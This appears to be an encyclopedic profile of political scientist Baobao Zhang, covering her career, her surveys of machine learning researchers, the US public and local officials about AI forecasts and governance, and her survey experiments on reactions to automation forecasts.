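# Baobao Zhang: career and research on public and expert opinion about AI governance

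## From Yale to Syracuse: training, posts and honors

Baobao Zhang is a political scientist at Syracuse University's Maxwell School of Citizenship and Public Affairs. Zhang studies what the public, machine learning researchers and government officials think about artificial intelligence (AI) and what rules they want for it. Zhang's field, AI governance, covers the laws, institutions and norms that shape how people develop and use AI.

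Zhang trained in survey statistics and the politics of the American welfare state, and began working on AI as a side project during her doctorate.

### Yale and the dissertation

Zhang earned a BA in political science (2013), an MA in statistics (2015) and a PhD in political science (2020) at Yale. Zhang's July 2023 CV also lists two years as an exchange scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in 2015–16 and 2018–19, and one at Nuffield College, Oxford, in 2017–18. A graduate research fellowship from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for part of the doctorate, providing $132,000 in tuition and stipend between 2014 and 2017.

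Zhang used her statistics degree as a data scientist for the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication from 2015 to 2018, and spent the summer of 2016 at the Data Lab of the Pew Research Center, a large US polling organization. She wrote two papers with climate researchers, one on recruiting survey respondents through Facebook advertisements and the other on how the effects of climate messages vary by place. She also coauthored a survey of 94 hospitals that treated trauma patients in war-affected Syria.

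Zhang's dissertation, "Three Essays on the Politics of American Social Programs", was mostly not about AI. On the *Research* page of her website, she describes its subject as the forces behind Americans' attitudes toward social programs. The first two essays, which do not concern AI, deal with policy feedback, the effect of an existing government program on the political attitudes and behavior of those it benefits. For example, if a government starts paying the hospital bills of the elderly, they have a benefit to protect. They may vote more often, or vote against politicians who propose cuts, which makes the program harder to cut. Zhang looked for such effects among people who benefited from programs such as government scholarships and Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over.

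Policy feedback is hard to measure because people who receive a benefit usually differ from everyone else in other ways. Medicare patients, for example, are older than most voters, and older people vote more regardless of insurance. Zhang therefore relied on experiments and quasi-experiments. In a quasi-experiment, a rule or accident divides otherwise similar people into those who get the benefit and those who do not. The textbook example is an age limit. People aged 64 and 65 are much alike, except that the 65-year-olds qualify for Medicare. Statisticians call a comparison across such a cutoff a regression discontinuity design, and Zhang gave a conference talk on the method in 2016.

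Two of Zhang's papers match the subjects of these essays. "Hands Off My Medicare?" was still a working paper in 2021. The other, which Zhang published with the political scientist Matto Mildenberger in 2020, has its negative result in the title: "Scientists' Political Behaviors Are Not Driven by Individual-level Government Benefits". Receiving a benefit does not automatically lead people to defend it, although policy feedback is a plausible theory.

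The third essay turned from benefits people already have to losses they might expect. It examined how expert forecasts about automation shaped Americans' beliefs about the future of work and their preferences for a government response. Like the other two essays, it concerned self-interest. If a benefit can give people a stake in politics, a threat to their jobs might do the same, and workers who learn that machines could replace them might demand retraining or a stronger safety net. Zhang has kept returning to the question of whether they do.

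Jacob Hacker, a Yale political scientist known for work on the American welfare state, was the teacher closest to this side of Zhang's research. Zhang helped teach Hacker's course on the politics of public policy in spring 2017 and listed Hacker first among four references in an August 2021 CV.

### AI work beside the doctorate

Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics who then taught at Yale, played the larger part in Zhang's turn to AI. Their collaboration seems to have begun with research methods. In 2014 Zhang was presenting "Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments", a paper on a common flaw in such experiments. She, Dafoe and Devin Caughey published it in 2018. In fall 2016 she assisted in Dafoe's course on advanced quantitative methods.

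That same year Zhang joined a team, including Dafoe, that surveyed machine learning researchers about future progress in AI. In *Baobao Zhang*, a career profile from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, Zhang dates her start in the field to this survey. She also tells newcomers that they can learn on the job and apply skills they already have, much as she did. She found the forecasting daunting because so much about AI progress and its effects on society was uncertain.

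Zhang spent the 2017–18 academic year in Oxford. Alongside the exchange post at Nuffield College, she worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded FHI in 2005 to study large-scale risks to humanity, including those from advanced AI. GovAI studied what governments, companies and the public might do about the technology. Dafoe became its director, and Zhang led its projects on public opinion and on the views of AI experts.

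GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit. Its former host there, FHI, closed in April 2024 after the university's philosophy faculty had frozen its hiring for several years. The Centre for the Governance of AI's staff page *Baobao Zhang* still lists Zhang as an affiliate and describes the group as a US charity with a British subsidiary.

The Oxford year also led to $250,000 in funding, which Zhang and Dafoe won from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund in 2018. It is the largest single sum in Zhang's 2023 CV. In January 2019, while Zhang was still a doctoral student, they published a report on American attitudes to AI through GovAI.

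### MIT, Harvard and Cornell

Zhang became a postdoctoral fellow in MIT's political science department in 2019, the year before Yale awarded her PhD. In 2019–20 she was also a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, which studies the law and politics of digital technology, and she stayed on as an affiliate in 2020–21.

In August 2019 *The New York Times* published Zhang's opinion piece "It's 2043. We Need a New American Dream for the A.I. Revolution". In September 2019 the Berkman Klein Center announced, in *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), a paper in which Zhang tested experimentally whether news about automation changes people's policy preferences. The news site Axios covered the paper, and MIT News relayed the coverage.

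In 2020 Zhang went to Cornell University as a Klarman Postdoctoral Fellow, with a main affiliation in government and a second in information science. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor of government who directs the university's Tech Policy Lab, became a frequent coauthor and later one of Zhang's referees. In response to the pandemic, they and other colleagues studied how Americans weighed privacy against surveillance, why people distrusted contact-tracing apps (phone software that warns users who have been near an infected person) and what made adults more willing to accept a vaccine.

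The funding was small, with $10,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and $9,000 from the Social Science Research Council, a US body that supports social research. According to Zhang, the US Senate cited a piece on contact-tracing apps that she, Kreps and Nina McMurry wrote for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The topic is related to AI governance because a contact-tracing app does little good unless many people install it, so its success depends on public trust.

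Published accounts disagree about how long Zhang was at Cornell. Her 2021 and 2023 CVs list two separate periods, 2020–21 and 2022–23. Her Maxwell School faculty profile at Syracuse, *Baobao Zhang*, and a later short biography on her own website list only 2020–21. She probably did return to Cornell after her first year at Syracuse. She wrote the 2021 CV before the second period began, so it doesn't show whether she went, but she kept the entry when she updated her CV in July 2023, just after that period ended. The updated CV also lists no Syracuse courses after spring 2022.

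The GovAI dates conflict as well. The Maxwell School lists Zhang as a research affiliate from 2018 to 2020. In her 2021 CV, Zhang gives the same start date but no end date. In her 2023 CV, she divides the affiliation into one at Oxford from 2018 to 2021 and one with the independent GovAI from 2021 onward, which fits the group's departure from the university. In the career profile, she describes working there in 2017–18, before any of these affiliations began. The Maxwell School's end date is probably out of date, because the same biography still describes a handbook Zhang co-edited as under contract, although the school lists the book under 2024 among her publications.

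### Syracuse

Zhang joined the Maxwell School as a tenure-track assistant professor of political science in fall 2021. She became a senior research associate at its Autonomous Systems Policy Institute and its Campbell Public Affairs Institute.

By August 2025, Zhang was Maxwell Dean Associate Professor of the Politics of AI, according to the Maxwell School news item *Baobao Zhang Awarded NSF CAREER Grant to Study Generative AI* (Youngman, 2025). She held the named post before her promotion, since her website biography calls her Maxwell Dean Assistant Professor of the Politics of AI. Her July 2023 CV does not list the post, so the school most likely created or awarded it after that.

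Zhang's teaching at Syracuse has shifted toward AI. In her first year she taught one course on the governance and ethics of AI, along with an introduction to American government and a doctoral course in quantitative analysis. A $2,500 grant from the Autonomous Systems Policy Institute supported new teaching in 2021. She still taught the doctoral methods course in spring 2025 and American government that fall, but in spring 2026 all three of her courses were seminars on AI and technology, one for undergraduates, one for graduate students and one on history and technology.

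### The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance

Zhang is one of seven editors of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, which Oxford University Press published in 2024. The others are Justin Bullock, Yu-Che Chen, Johannes Himmelreich, Valerie Hudson, Anton Korinek and Matthew Young. Bullock, Himmelreich, Hudson and Zhang had already written a 2020 paper with two co-authors, "Contribution to a European Agenda for AI", which the Berkman Klein Center published. The editors had a contract for the handbook by August 2021, and it was still forthcoming two years later.

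Zhang also wrote the chapter on public opinion, a review of existing surveys that she released early as a preprint. In *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2021) reports that people in East Asia trust AI more, while women and people of lower socioeconomic status trust it less across regions. Responses to questions about particular uses, such as facial recognition or autonomous weapons, are more complicated, so measuring general trust in AI only partly helps a government predict how people will react to a given system.

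The chapter closes with four topics for future research: trust in the institutions that build and deploy AI, the influence of knowledge and experience, differences between groups of people, and whether attitudes predict behavior. The question about knowledge soon shaped Zhang's own plans. In 2022 she won funding for a public assembly, a meeting in which ordinary residents learn about AI before they give their opinion.

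### Honors and grants

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which brings researchers from different disciplines into long-running networks, made Zhang an Azrieli Global Scholar for 2021–2023. The award included CA$100,000 for any research purpose, CA$5,000 for career development, and membership in CIFAR's Innovation, Equity and the Future of Prosperity program. In *Baobao Zhang*, CIFAR describes her research as a study of how mass politics can make it hard for governments to address the inequalities that new technology creates, for instance by helping workers who lose out to automation. This research returns to her dissertation's question about the welfare state, with AI as the cause of the problem.

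In 2021, Zhang shared a second CIFAR grant with five colleagues. It was worth CA$50,000 and came from a fund that CIFAR runs with the Jacobs Foundation. All six, with others, co-wrote a 2024 *Nature Human Behaviour* article on causal inference.

In 2022 Zhang joined the first group of early career fellows in AI2050, a philanthropic program supported by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt. The fellowship paid for the public assembly, which was planned to bring together 40 randomly selected members of the US public to learn about high-risk AI systems and deliberate about their governance (AI2050, *Baobao Zhang*). The Maxwell School's *In the News* lists the grant as up to $200,000. Syracuse University's *Public Voices Fellowship Supports Maxwell Professor's AI Research* (2023) later gave the amount as $200,000 over two years and the number of fellows in the group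 as 15.

Another award, the Public Voices Fellowship on Technology in the Public Interest for 2023–24, prompted that article. The OpEd Project, which trains underrepresented experts to write for the public, runs the fellowship with money from the MacArthur Foundation and chose 20 fellows that year. Syracuse University reported that Zhang planned to use the year to publish opinion pieces and speak publicly about the uses and risks of AI. The university did not report a dollar value for the fellowship, which mainly offers support with public writing and contact with experts and journalists.

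The Maxwell School names Zhang as a winner of a red-teaming competition that ran from October 2024 to January 2025 under Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, a program of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In red-teaming, people deliberately attack a system to try to make it produce harmful or forbidden output, so that its makers learn where it fails. The competition win is the only honor on Zhang's list for testing AI systems directly. The school does not mention a prize or the winning entry.

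Zhang's largest award, $567,491, came in August 2025 from the NSF's Faculty Early Career Development (CAREER) program, for a study of generative AI in American workplaces. The program supports younger faculty who combine strong research with teaching. The award was more than twice what Zhang and Dafoe had won together in 2018.

In December 2025 the journal *Industrial and Corporate Change* gave Zhang an Editor's Choice Award. The Maxwell School does not name the winning article, but it is almost certainly *Workplace governance and labor perceptions of technological risks and benefits*, Zhang's only known article in that journal, written with the political scientists Jane Gingrich and Nicole Wu. The three try to explain why some workers organize against new technology because they fear it will increase inequality, while more often workers adopt it or put up with it. They look at who holds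 power in a workplace and how that power changes a new technology's effects on the people there.

The article grew out of the CIFAR program and appeared in a special issue by its members. Breznitz, Gingrich and Zehavi (2025) illustrate the idea in *Innovation and equity*, the introduction to the issue. Amazon tracks warehouse workers' movements second by second to speed them up, and the workers resent it. Miners carry similar devices as safety equipment and value them, partly because employers consulted them about the design and use. The article itself is conceptual and reports no new survey, so its explanation is left for others to test. In the dissertation, Zhang had asked how individual Americans respond to a forecast, but here the response depends on the workplace and on how much say workers have in it.

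As of August 2026, the Maxwell School still listed Zhang as an associate professor with the same named post and as a senior research associate at the Campbell Public Affairs Institute. Her faculty profile did not mention the Autonomous Systems Policy Institute, which the school had named as a second affiliation a year earlier. The most recent honor on the profile was the journal award.

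## Surveys of researchers, the public and local officials

Zhang first surveyed machine learning (ML) researchers about AI in 2016. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed American adults in 2018, a larger team surveyed ML researchers again in 2019, and Zhang later helped survey local US officials in 2022 and 2023. Only the 2023 survey came after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, so most people who answered the earlier surveys had not yet used a modern AI system.

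### Who answered

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, led the 2016 survey. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers with papers at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading ML conferences, and 352 (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016 (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, because people with strong views about AI might otherwise have been keener to take part.

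For the 2018 survey, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 American adults online between 6 and 14 June. It then selected 2,000 who matched the adult population on gender, age, race and education, and weighted their answers. YouGov draws on a standing panel of volunteers, so there is no response rate to compare with the one for the survey of researchers. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) call their findings "more suggestive than conclusive" in *Artificial Intelligence*. They published the governance results again in 2020 as a conference paper, "US Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence".

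The 2019 survey again covered NeurIPS and ICML researchers, this time those with papers at the 2018 meetings, along with people who had answered in 2016. Of 3,030 researchers contacted, 524 (17%) completed at least part of it between 16 September and 13 October 2019. One in ten won a $250 gift card. The main paper is *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021). A companion paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), reports the same 524 responses but only 2,652 people contacted, a rate of 20%. The larger total probably includes the 352 people from 2016, although adding them to 2,652 gives 3,004, not 3,030.

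Four of Zhang's regular collaborators worked with her and Dafoe on the 2019 survey. Michael Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who writes about AI and military power. Lauren Kahn worked at Perry World House, a research center at the same university. Markus Anderljung and Noemi Dreksler were at GovAI. According to the governance paper's contribution statement, Zhang, Dafoe, Anderljung and Horowitz designed the research, Zhang and Anderljung collected the data, and Zhang and Dreksler analyzed it. All six wrote the paper, but only Zhang was involved at every stage.

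### When would machines match people?

The surveys used the term "high-level machine intelligence", or a close variant, for AI that can do nearly all human tasks. The exact definition varied between surveys. In 2016 it meant that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The respondents' combined forecast gave this a 50% chance of happening within 45 years, by about 2061.

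Grace and colleagues asked some respondents a nearly identical question, about when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and got an answer of 122 years. It's hard to see how machines could do every task by 2061 and still need most of another century to do every job. Respondents' answers also implied later dates when they estimated how likely the technology was by a given year than when they named the year it would reach a given probability. The team averaged the answers to the two versions because nobody knew which was more accurate. Many researchers probably had no settled forecast before the survey.

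The public expected the technology much sooner. The median respondent to Zhang and Dafoe's survey gave it a 54% chance of being developed by 2028. Zhang and Dafoe defined it more loosely, as machines doing almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person does today. This might explain some of the gap, but they doubted that it explained much, because a 2017 pilot with different wording had also produced early dates.

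A better reason to distrust the 54% is how respondents answered the same survey's questions about 15 global risks, such as the use of weapons of mass destruction. Each risk was defined as something that would do significant harm to at least a tenth of the world's population, yet the average answers implied that about eight of the 15 would happen within ten years. Zhang and Dafoe warn against reading those probabilities literally and suggest that respondents may have chosen answers near the middle of the scale. Respondents could easily have done the same when asked about a technology few of them had considered before.

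In 2019 the new group of ML researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 data with the same statistical method, got 2058, and concluded that opinion had been stable. But the 2019 definition was easier to meet than the 2016 one, so the date should have moved earlier if nothing else had changed. The team also compared the answers of 49 people who took both surveys and saw the 2016 definition each time. Their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people the change could be due to chance.

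Predictions about narrower tasks moved earlier instead. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and those in 2019 said 2034. The 2016 group gave even odds that AI would master a set of Atari video games by late 2033, and the 2019 group said 2024. In March 2020, about six months after most of the 2019 group had answered, DeepMind published a system that did it. Another system beat top poker players about two years before the 2016 group's date. But the 2016 group didn't consistently underestimate AI, since they had expected about four of the listed milestones by January 2022 and only two had arrived.

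Forecasts changed sharply after ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on an October 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. Zhang was not involved. The survey used the 2016 definition with small clarifications, and the 50% date was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. The result still depended heavily on how the question was framed, with the date 17 years away in one version and 34 in the other.

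The most recent comparable expert survey, Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It covers a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others, along with "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happened, the expert's median date was 2050, compared with 2047 for superforecasters.

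| Asked in | Who answered | What AI must do | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | ML researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2061 | Grace and colleagues |
| 2018 | US adults | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median person | 54% by 2028 | Zhang and Dafoe |
| 2019 | ML researchers | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 50% by 2060 | Zhang and colleagues |
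| 2023 | AI researchers | As in 2016 | 50% by 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
| 2026 | Mixed expert panel | At least 90% of non-physical work tasks, better than nine in ten professionals, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Forecasting Research |

The last two rows don't show that experts have become more cautious since 2023. The 2026 question left out physical work but required higher quality and a panel's agreement that the goal had been met. Other forecasts are much earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, puts the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power in the 2030s.

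AI has already overtaken some of these expectations. In 2023, researchers placed solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous open questions in mathematics, among the distant milestones. AI agents at OpenAI solved one in September 2026. The 2026 panel's median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. In May 2026, the best model measured had an 80% success rate on tasks of just over three hours. By December, models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though not necessarily 80% of the time.

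### What researchers and the public wanted

In 2018 more Americans supported developing AI (41%) than opposed it (22%), and 82% agreed that AI, robots or both need careful management. Support was higher among men, college graduates and people with high incomes. The public was more pessimistic about high-level machine intelligence. On balance, 34% expected it to harm humanity, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", and 26% expected it to do good. Machine learning researchers were more optimistic, and in 2019 the median researcher gave a 2% probability to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

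A similar gap still existed in 2026, when Forecasting Research found that 57.5% of its experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public.

Although researchers were hopeful about AI, 68% said in 2019 that AI safety research should have higher priority, up from 48% in 2016. Some of that rise may come from a new definition of safety research, one that few engineers would object to. The 2016 survey described it as work aimed mainly at reducing risk rather than improving what AI can do, and its examples included long-term threats to human existence. The 2019 survey described it as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend.

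A majority (59%) also agreed that ML institutions should practice pre-publication review for work that might cause harm, while a third disagreed. The survey defined this review as requiring the lead and senior authors to discuss the ethics of publishing for at least an hour, which could lead them to withhold part of the work. While 84% said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. This left room for a norm under which researchers publish their ideas but sometimes withhold a dangerous system.

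Opinion was strongest on lethal autonomous weapons, which the survey defined as systems that, once activated by a human, can target and fire on their own. Of the 306 researchers asked, 58% strongly opposed other researchers in their country working on these weapons for its military, and another 16% somewhat opposed it. Only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics, so the objection was not to military work in general. If their own organization took up autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to. Fewer would surely do so in practice, since saying so in a survey carries no risk. But employee protests could still influence companies. In 2018, some 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon computer vision program, and Google let the contract lapse.

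In the survey, researchers also rated how much they would trust various organizations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Non-governmental scientific organizations scored highest, at 2.12, and the European Union scored 1.98. OpenAI scored 1.50, Google 1.35 and Facebook 0.58. Researchers and the public disagreed most about the US military, which scored 0.73 among researchers working in the US and 1.56 among the American public. The public trusted international bodies much less than researchers did. The United Nations, for example, scored 1.74 among researchers and 1.06 among the public.

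These comparisons are rough. The public survey asked about confidence in the military to develop AI and in the UN to manage it, while researchers answered one question covering both. The UN comparison is also between researchers from many countries and the American public. But researchers who worked in the US rated the UN 1.77, so nationality can't be the main explanation for the difference. If the US government gave the military control of AI policy, voters would approve more than the researchers it needed to build the systems.

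Governments also compete for AI researchers. In *Skilled and Mobile*, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021) used the 2019 survey to ask researchers which countries they had a better than 25% chance of moving to within three years. Among those living outside the US, 58% named the US, ahead of the UK (35%) and Canada (28%). Because the threshold was only 25%, these figures show interest in moving rather than how many researchers were likely to move. Nearly all respondents (91%) said professional opportunities mattered to such decisions. Among those already in the US, 69% said visa and immigration problems were a serious obstacle to good AI research in their country, compared with 44% in the UK and 29% in Canada.

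### How much weight the numbers can bear

To keep the surveys short, the teams showed each person only some of the questions. Members of the public and the researchers surveyed in 2019 each rated the importance of 5 governance challenges, drawn at random from 13, on a 0–3 scale, so on average about 769 of the 2,000 adults and at most about 202 of the 524 researchers rated each challenge.

The 95% margin of error for an average is roughly 1.96 times the standard deviation (how widely the answers spread), divided by the square root of the number of answers. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.8 in both groups:

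- Public: 1.96 × 0.8 ÷ √769 ≈ 0.06
- Researchers: 1.96 × 0.8 ÷ √202 ≈ 0.11

The margin of error for the difference between the groups combines both groups' margins and is about 0.12. The actual margin was slightly larger because some researchers never rated the challenges, and each challenge received only 147 to 179 ratings.

Zhang and colleagues write that researchers gave slightly more importance than the public to safe autonomous vehicles (2.58 against 2.56), bias in criminal justice (2.59 against 2.53) and critical AI failures (2.57 against 2.47), but all three differences could be due to chance. The gap over the risks of US–China competition, which researchers rated 1.77 and the public 2.52, is too large to be due to chance, but the question's wording might explain it. The question asked how important it was for companies and governments to *manage* the issue carefully, and the team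 suggests that researchers may have thought the danger was real but that careful management would not help.

The US military's score of 0.73 among researchers is based on only 56 respondents, while its score among the public is based on 638. The gap between the two scores is 0.83, well above the margin of error of about 0.2.

More than four in five researchers didn't reply, and margins of error don't account for how they might have differed from those who did. The 2019 team looked up public information on a random sample of 446 nonrespondents. Compared with this sample, respondents were cited less often and were more likely to be doctoral students or to work in academia. The team saw no "concerning levels of response bias". That seems right for autonomous weapons, since academics and industry researchers opposed the work almost equally. It seems less certain for the US military, which academics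 scored at 0.54 and industry researchers at 1.00. Having too many academics among the respondents would pull the average down, though even the industry score was well below the public's.

Nobody could look up how much the researchers who didn't respond cared about AI policy. If researchers worried about AI were more likely to answer, the 68% figure for support for more safety research is too high. With a 17% response rate, overall support would fall below half if support among nonrespondents were below about 46%. That is possible, since the 2016 figure was 48%, but it would take a large difference between respondents and nonrespondents.

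The teams registered their analysis plans in advance for the 2018 and 2019 surveys, which makes it harder to hunt for striking results afterward. They offered a "don't know" option on almost every question and replaced those answers with the overall average. This doesn't change the average, but it makes opinion look slightly more uniform than it was. The 2019 team also kept individual answers private because the field is so small that colleagues might have recognized one another, so outsiders must rely on the published breakdowns.

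### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The surveys of officials recorded a change in opinion as it happened. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed random samples of officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents through CivicPulse, a nonprofit that polls elected officials. They received 524 complete responses in spring 2022 (coincidentally the same as the number of ML researchers) and 504 in May and June 2023. Sophia Hatz is a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University in Sweden.

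The share of officials who agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government" rose from 56% to 74% in a year. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The two waves were separate samples, so some of the change could come from who answered, but the 2023 sample contained slightly more Republicans, which should have lowered overall support. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, although Hatz and colleagues point out that they can't separate its effect from that of other events that year.

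Of the officials asked about specific federal policies for 2025 to 2050, 80% supported stricter data privacy rules, 76% supported retraining for workers at risk from automation, and 72% supported rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Each official saw only 5 of the 15 policies, so each figure is based on about a third of the sample. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, was the only proposal that a majority (58%) rejected. Democrats and Republicans differed more over these policies, and over how much government should do about AI, than over AI's likely effects. Officials of both parties broadly expected more surveillance and misinformation.

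Over half of the local officials surveyed said they were not well enough informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Hatz and colleagues recommend training for officials. This training seems needed, since some cities and counties were already writing rules for their own use of AI by 2023.

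## Experiments on how people react to forecasts of automation

The surveys of local officials could not show whether ChatGPT caused the rise in support for regulation, because every official had lived through the same year and there was no comparison group. Comparing people who follow AI news with those who don't would not solve this, since the two groups also differ in other ways.

In a survey experiment, researchers create the missing comparison group by randomly giving respondents different texts to read, then asking everyone the same questions. Because the texts are assigned at random, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. Any difference in their answers is then the effect of the text plus random noise, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains.

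Zhang used experiments to test an idea from her dissertation that workers will want more help from the government if they learn that machines could replace them. In two studies, one before ChatGPT's release and one after, learning this did not make workers want more help.

### The information equivalence problem

Random assignment can show that a text changed people's answers, but not which of their beliefs caused the change. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) examines this problem.

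Their main example is whether citizens of democracies are reluctant to attack other democracies. Researchers describe a country that is building nuclear weapons, tell half the respondents that it is a democracy and the other half that it isn't, and ask whether they would support an attack. Lower support for attacking the democracy could reflect respect for democracy, but people who read the word "democracy" may also imagine a richer, European country allied with the United States, and may be reluctant to bomb an ally.

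Information equivalence is the condition that the versions of the text change only the belief under study. Let Z be the version a respondent reads (1 for "democracy", 0 for "not a democracy") and B the respondent's beliefs about everything else in the scenario, such as the country's location. The condition is that, for every respondent:

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

If it fails, the measured effect of the text could be larger or smaller than the effect of believing that the country is a democracy, or in the opposite direction.

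Dafoe and colleagues predicted that respondents would infer other traits that usually go with democracy. In July 2015 they tested this on 3,080 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After reading the scenario, respondents guessed ten background facts about the country, including its region, wealth, main religion and trade with the United States. Most of the questions were about the country ten years earlier, so its present government could not be the cause. Researchers call these placebo tests because they look for an effect where there should be none. In the basic version, the word "democracy" shifted all ten beliefs.

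Of the three remedies the team tried, asking respondents to treat the scenario as general, rather than about a real country, did almost nothing. Adding details about trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences in people's guesses about those and closely related points, but their guesses about region, wealth and religion still differed.

The most effective remedy was a story in which luck decided whether the country stayed a democracy. The team calls this design an embedded natural experiment. An officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version, the president dies and the army takes over. In the other, the bullet hits the president's shoulder and democracy survives. Because only the bullet's path separates the two versions, readers have little reason to assume that the countries differ in other ways.

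This design has problems too. It covers only countries where a single shooting could end democracy, and readers may sympathize with a wounded president. To check for sympathy, the team wrote another version in which killing a dictator brought democracy, and got a similar result. A lottery also fell short in a related experiment on job promotions. Respondents read that they had won or lost a lottery for free childcare at work, but winners and losers still imagined different employers. Winning may have suggested that the employer offered plenty of places.

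In the democracy experiment, people were less willing to attack a democracy under every design. A failure of information equivalence therefore doesn't prove a result wrong, but it does give researchers a reason to check it. Dafoe and colleagues found any sign that researchers were aware of the problem in only 14% of the scenario-based experiments they reviewed.

### "No Rage Against the Machines"

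Zhang presented early results on automation anxiety in 2018 and released "No Rage Against the Machines" as a working paper in 2019. The paper appeared in 2022 in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society, so all the experiments predate ChatGPT.

According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), Americans often blame immigration and trade for lost jobs, although automation is likely to take far more jobs in the coming years. If people oppose immigration and trade because they have misjudged the threat to jobs, correcting the mistake should soften their opposition and make them keener on retraining.

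In three experiments, Zhang had respondents read evidence that automation was a much greater risk to jobs than immigration or trade. This changed their view of how far automation threatened American jobs, but they remained just as opposed to globalization, and their support for policies to prepare workers did not increase. Axios reported that people "didn't shift their beliefs", which is right about immigration and trade but not about automation.

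Zhang told Axios that economic anxiety might not be the main reason people supported Donald Trump, and that feeling threatened by immigrants and foreign workers could matter more. The experiments fit that explanation but don't establish it. People who fear losing their jobs to immigrants have no reason to worry less about immigration when they learn that they might lose those jobs to robots first. If automation leaves fewer jobs, competition for the rest could seem worse. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution also told Axios that workers may worry about immigrants taking their jobs as automation spreads, and about American identity.

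The result on retraining is harder to dismiss. A greater threat from machines gives people a direct reason to want help finding other work, but respondents who accepted that the threat was greater still didn't ask for more help.

### "Future Shock or Future Shrug?"

After ChatGPT's release, Zhang returned to the question with Anil Menon, a political scientist at the University of California, Merced. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 US adults, this time varying how soon respondents were told the threat would arrive. They published the results in *The Journal of Politics* in 2025.

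Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to make workers replaceable in many jobs, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each group read a different arrival date for this "transformative AI" (2026, 2030 or 2060), while a control group read no timeline. Respondents then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry about job loss, and gave their views on policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

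The study draws on construal level theory, a psychological theory that people tend to think about events distant in time in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. A threat two years away should therefore feel more real than one 36 years away, so Menon and Zhang expected the early dates to increase demand for government action.

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of the policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups and compared them with the control group, they found greater concern about technological unemployment in the forecast groups but no difference in policy preferences.

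The university's longer summary, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), contradicts itself on this point. It first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, then that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry. The abstract supports the second statement. Worry probably rose a little in all three groups, but only the 2060 group's increase was statistically significant on its own. The increase was also significant when the groups were combined, helped by the larger sample. Reading any forecast therefore raised concern modestly, but Menon and Zhang detected no additional effect from an earlier date.

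The results also don't establish that distant forecasts frighten people more. One group can differ significantly from the control group while another doesn't, even when the two barely differ from each other. With three groups and several questions, one significant result could also be due to chance.

### Did the date change only the date?

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have caused more worry because people found it more credible. This is an information equivalence problem of the kind Zhang had described in 2018. Changing 2060 to 2026 brings the threat closer, but it may also make people suspect the experts of hype. If a closer date raises worry and disbelief lowers it, the two effects could cancel out, and the date would appear not to matter.

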